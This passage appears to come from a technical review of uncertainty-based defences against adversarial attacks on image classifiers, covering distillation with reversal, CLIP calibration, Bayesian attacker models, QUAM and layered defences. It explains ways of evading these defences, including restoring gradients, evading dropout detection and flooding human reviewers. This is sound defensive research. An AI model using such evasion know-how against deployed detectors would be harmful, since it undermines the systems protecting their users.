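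Distillation also changes how far a given κ moves an image past the decision boundary. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 10 stops when the target class leads by 10 logits. On the distilled network, that point is just past the boundary, where reversal works. The attacker would need a κ of roughly 1,000 to go as far as κ = 10 did on the ordinary network. *TENET* used the same κ on both networks, so its result for high-confidence attacks on the distilled network covers only images near the boundary.

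Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation in 2016. The loss attacks also fail only because the gradients vanish, and an attacker who has the network's weights can restore them by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax, which doesn't change the predicted class. PGD would then probably work much as it does on the ordinary network, where reversal hardly affects it.

Comparison with the best robust classifiers also suggests that the attacks were weak. On a larger network, VGG-19, the distilled version had an accuracy of 89.5% before reversal, and BIM, the most successful of the seven attacks, fooled it 8.9% of the time, which implies a robust accuracy of about 81%. Tramèr put the robust accuracy of the best classifier of 2021 at about 79% with a budget of 4/255, the budget in *TENET*'s smaller CIFAR-10 tests. A distilled VGG-19 is unlikely to have matched the best robust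 training then available.

### Attackers who know about reversal

*TENET* includes one adaptive test, but the attack doesn't target reversal. Tuna and colleagues added two image filters, which block gradients, to both an ordinary network and the full defence. The attacker ignored the filters when computing gradients, a standard technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. PGD then fooled the ordinary network 37.1% of the time and *TENET* 1.8% of the time. Tuna and colleagues attribute the difference to the distilled network's vanishing gradients, which the attacker did not try to restore.

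A proper test would restore the gradients, include reversal in the attack loop, and count an attack as successful only if the label was still wrong after reversal. It should also cover attacks that exploit reversal itself. Because reversal attacks the predicted label whether or not it is correct, an attacker could leave an image on the correct side of the boundary but close enough for the defence to push it across. That would take a smaller change than an ordinary attack. The filter may prevent this on many images, but the lost accuracy on clean images shows that reversal sometimes overturns correct labels.

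Reversal is also slow. On a laptop processor, classifying a batch of 64 MNIST images took 1.51 seconds with the defence and about 4 milliseconds without it.

A defender can try to reverse an attack without using the classifier's uncertainty. In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) observe that attacks also disrupt image structure unrelated to the label. They modify the image to restore that structure, and report better robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. Their signal doesn't depend on how far the attacker pushed the image past an uncertainty peak, which seems an advantage over *TENET*, although an attacker could try to preserve the structure too.

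### Retraining on uncertain inputs

Instead of repairing inputs as they arrive, a defender can look for uncertain inputs beforehand and train on them. Unal, Catak and colleagues (2022), in *Towards robust autonomous driving systems through adversarial test set generation*, did this for a network that recognises nine kinds of object, such as cars, cyclists and animals, from a car's laser scanner. For each training input, they searched for the noise $n$ that minimises

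$$\frac{\alpha}{U(x+n)} + \|n\| + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y = y]$$

The first term is small when uncertainty is high, and the second keeps the noise small. The third adds a penalty of β if the prediction is still correct. An evolutionary algorithm searched for noise patterns by varying and recombining candidates, so the search required no gradients. The network was then retrained with the altered inputs added to its training data.

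Accuracy rose from 62% to 73% with α = β = 0.6, the best of 16 settings. The average gain was about 4 percentage points, but four settings lowered accuracy, one of them by 9 points. On PointNet, an architecture designed for laser-scan data, accuracy rose from about 85% to about 96%.

The paper describes the retrained network as secure against attacks, but it reports no results for FGSM, PGD or any other standard gradient attack. Such attacks may find errors that an evolutionary search misses, so the results are better evidence that the method generates useful training data than that it works as a defence.

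Average uncertainty also fell after retraining, which Unal and colleagues count as an improvement. It is an improvement if the predictions are now right, but when a network is wrong about an altered input and certain of its answer, a detector that relies on uncertainty is less likely to catch the error. The prior networks of Malinin and Gales instead learn to be more uncertain on attacked images. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz and colleagues introduced in 2020, also controls the network's confidence directly during training. A defender has to choose between these behaviours according to what the rest of the system needs.

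### Keeping CLIP's uncertainty honest

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text prompt for each class, so it can handle classes it had no labelled training images for. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that attacks often lower its uncertainty as well as its accuracy. They saw this on CIFAR-10 with both AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, using changes of at most 1/255, and saw the same trend on other datasets.

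Earlier ways of making CLIP robust mostly pull an attacked image towards the prompt for its true class and ignore how similar it should be to the other prompts. For instance, a photograph of a wolf should stay fairly close to "dog". Other methods match softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between similarities, not on their overall level.

Lu and colleagues keep both by treating the similarities as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. If $c_k$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $k$, between −1 and 1, then

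$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{c_k+1}{0.07}\right), \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{epistemic score} = \frac{C}{\sum_j\alpha_j + C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Take two classes and compare similarities of (0.30, 0.20) with (0.20, 0.10). The leading class has a probability of 81% in both cases, but the epistemic score is about four times as high in the second, because the image matches neither prompt as well.

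The scores are tiny, at about 0.00000001 and 0.00000006, so they can rank images but are poor absolute measures of doubt. The Dirichlet distribution is so narrow at these values that the aleatoric part almost equals the entropy of the average prediction. In practice, the only information the method adds to entropy is the overall level of similarity.

Lu and colleagues fine-tune only CLIP's image encoder. They attack the training images and train the encoder so that the whole Dirichlet distribution for an attacked image resembles the one for the clean image. They report better calibration under attack, competitive robustness and little loss of clean accuracy across 16 single-label datasets and one multi-label dataset.

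Matching the distributions for clean and attacked images has a different aim from detection. If the match were perfect, the network would give an attacked image the same prediction and uncertainty as the clean one, leaving nothing to flag. That is the best outcome, but when the match fails, the defender still needs uncertainty to rise, and matching distributions doesn't directly train the network to raise it.

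### Modelling the attacker

All these defences measure uncertainty about the label. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) also model uncertainty about the attack. They represent the attacker by a channel, which is a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ over the altered input $x'$, given the clean input $x$ and the model's weights $\theta$. The channel can be plain Gaussian noise, PGD with random settings, a mixture of several attacks, or a separate network trained to produce attacks. In principle it could also describe an attacker who targets the entropy and leaves the label unchanged.

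The reactive defence works backwards from the input it receives. It considers what the clean input might have been, weights each candidate by how likely the attacker was to turn it into $x'$, and averages the predictions. The simplest version uses the training inputs $x_i$ as candidates, together with sampled models that have weights $\theta_s$:

$$p(y\mid x') \approx \underset{s}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\Big[\sum_{i} w_{si}\,p(y\mid x_i,\theta_s)\Big], \qquad w_{si} \propto p(x'\mid x_i,\theta_s)$$

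For each sampled model, the candidates' weights $w_{si}$ add up to 1.

Suppose the channel adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and two training images lie at distances of 1.0 and 1.5 from the input. The nearer one gets 92% of the weight. The sampled models never classify $x'$ itself, so an attack on their predictions at $x'$ has no direct effect. However, the method amounts to a vote among training images weighted by their pixel distance from the input, which is a poor way to compare photographs.

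Another version of the reactive defence also gives more weight to the sampled models that best explain the input. With Gaussian noise the two versions are the same, because the channel doesn't depend on the models' weights. Arce and colleagues point out that both need the whole training set at test time. Both also need the probability of each possible attack result, which has no formula for an iterative attack like PGD. A defender can run PGD to produce examples but can't easily calculate how likely it was to produce a given image.

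The proactive defence avoids these problems by moving the work into training. It chooses weights that give the true label a high average probability over the attacks in the channel:

$$p(\theta\mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i}\mathbb{E}_{x'\mid x_i,\theta}\big[p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\big]$$

If the channel always produces the worst attack and the defender keeps one set of weights, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. Prediction takes no more computation than it does for any other Bayesian network.

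The network that does best on average across attacks may not be the one that does best against the worst attack. Suppose three attacks leave network A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for the true class, and leave network B with 0.6 each time. A has the higher average (0.63 against 0.60), but an attacker who can choose will use the third attack and defeat it. The average is a sensible objective if the defender doesn't know which attack to expect and the attacker isn't choosing the attack in response to the defence. Adversarial training against one attack tends to be weak against kinds of attack that were missing from training, but Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can protect against these too.

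### Searching for a network that disagrees

Ensembles and dropout estimate disagreement from a few sampled models. According to *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (QUAM, 2023), sampling by plausibility alone tends to miss less common models that disagree strongly.

Suppose 99% of the plausible models predict (1, 0) for some input and the remaining 1% predict (0, 1). The true mutual information is 0.056 nats. A random sample of five models has about a 5% chance of including at least one model from the 1%, and a sample of 20 has an 18% chance. If the sample includes none, the estimated mutual information is zero. QUAM instead searches for weights that are plausible given the training data but give different predictions for the input. The resulting networks are called adversarial models, and they differ from adversarial examples in that the search changes the network rather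 than the input.

Evasion could be harder if the defender searches for a plausible network that disagrees after seeing the input. Carlini and Wagner evaded dropout-based detection by finding inputs on which a set of sampled networks agreed, which works because the defender's next sample will probably resemble the attacker's. Against a defender who searches for disagreement, the attacker needs an input for which the search finds no such network.

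The same search could also raise false alarms. A large network has so many weights that some setting of them may fit the training data almost perfectly and still give a strange answer on a clean photograph. The score is useful only if changing the network's answer requires a smaller loss of plausibility in the weights for attacked images than for clean ones. Tests on unusual but unaltered photographs can't show whether this is true, because nobody has optimised those photographs against the search. QUAM also has to run an optimisation for each input, whereas an ensemble needs only a few forward passes.

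### Putting the layers together

No single defence covers every attack, so a defender might combine robust training, a disagreement score for each input, a test on batches of queries, and human review of doubtful cases.

| Layer | What it addresses | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Small changes that would flip a label or move the uncertainty | Larger changes, and errors on clean inputs |
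| Disagreement score | Errors near the boundary, and some unfamiliar inputs | Errors far past the boundary, on which the models agree |
| Batch test | Bursts of attacked queries | A single attacked query, or a few among many clean ones |
| Referral to a person | Cases that another layer has flagged | Confident errors that no layer flagged |

Researchers have tested some pairs of these layers. Malinin and Gales combined training on attacked images with an uncertainty score in their prior networks, and tested them against attackers who knew about both. Ledda and colleagues attacked the entropy of adversarially trained networks. Smith and Gal tested ensembles of dropout networks, but without a batch test or robust training. Zhou and colleagues propose following their batch test, USAD, with a detector for single inputs. Most studies of referral have simulated it by rejecting the least certain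 predictions, with no people involved. No one appears to have tested all four layers together against an attacker who knows about them.

The layers also affect one another. Adversarial training makes the network underconfident, so a defender who adds it has to reset the referral threshold. Reversal lowers uncertainty by design, so the defender should measure an input's uncertainty before reversal. An attacker could flood the reviewers by making many correct predictions look uncertain. A batch test might notice this, which no other layer is designed to do, but USAD's published tests used images that fooled the classifier, so they did not cover this kind of attack.

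Multiplying the layers' miss rates is a poor way to estimate the strength of the combination, because it assumes that the layers miss attacks independently. Under that assumption, three layers that each miss 30% of attacks would together miss 2.7%. If all three miss the same 30%, the combination is no better than one layer. The actual miss rate is probably between these two figures, and it may be closer to 30% for attacks like PGD, because pushing an image far past the boundary both causes the error and makes the models agree on it.
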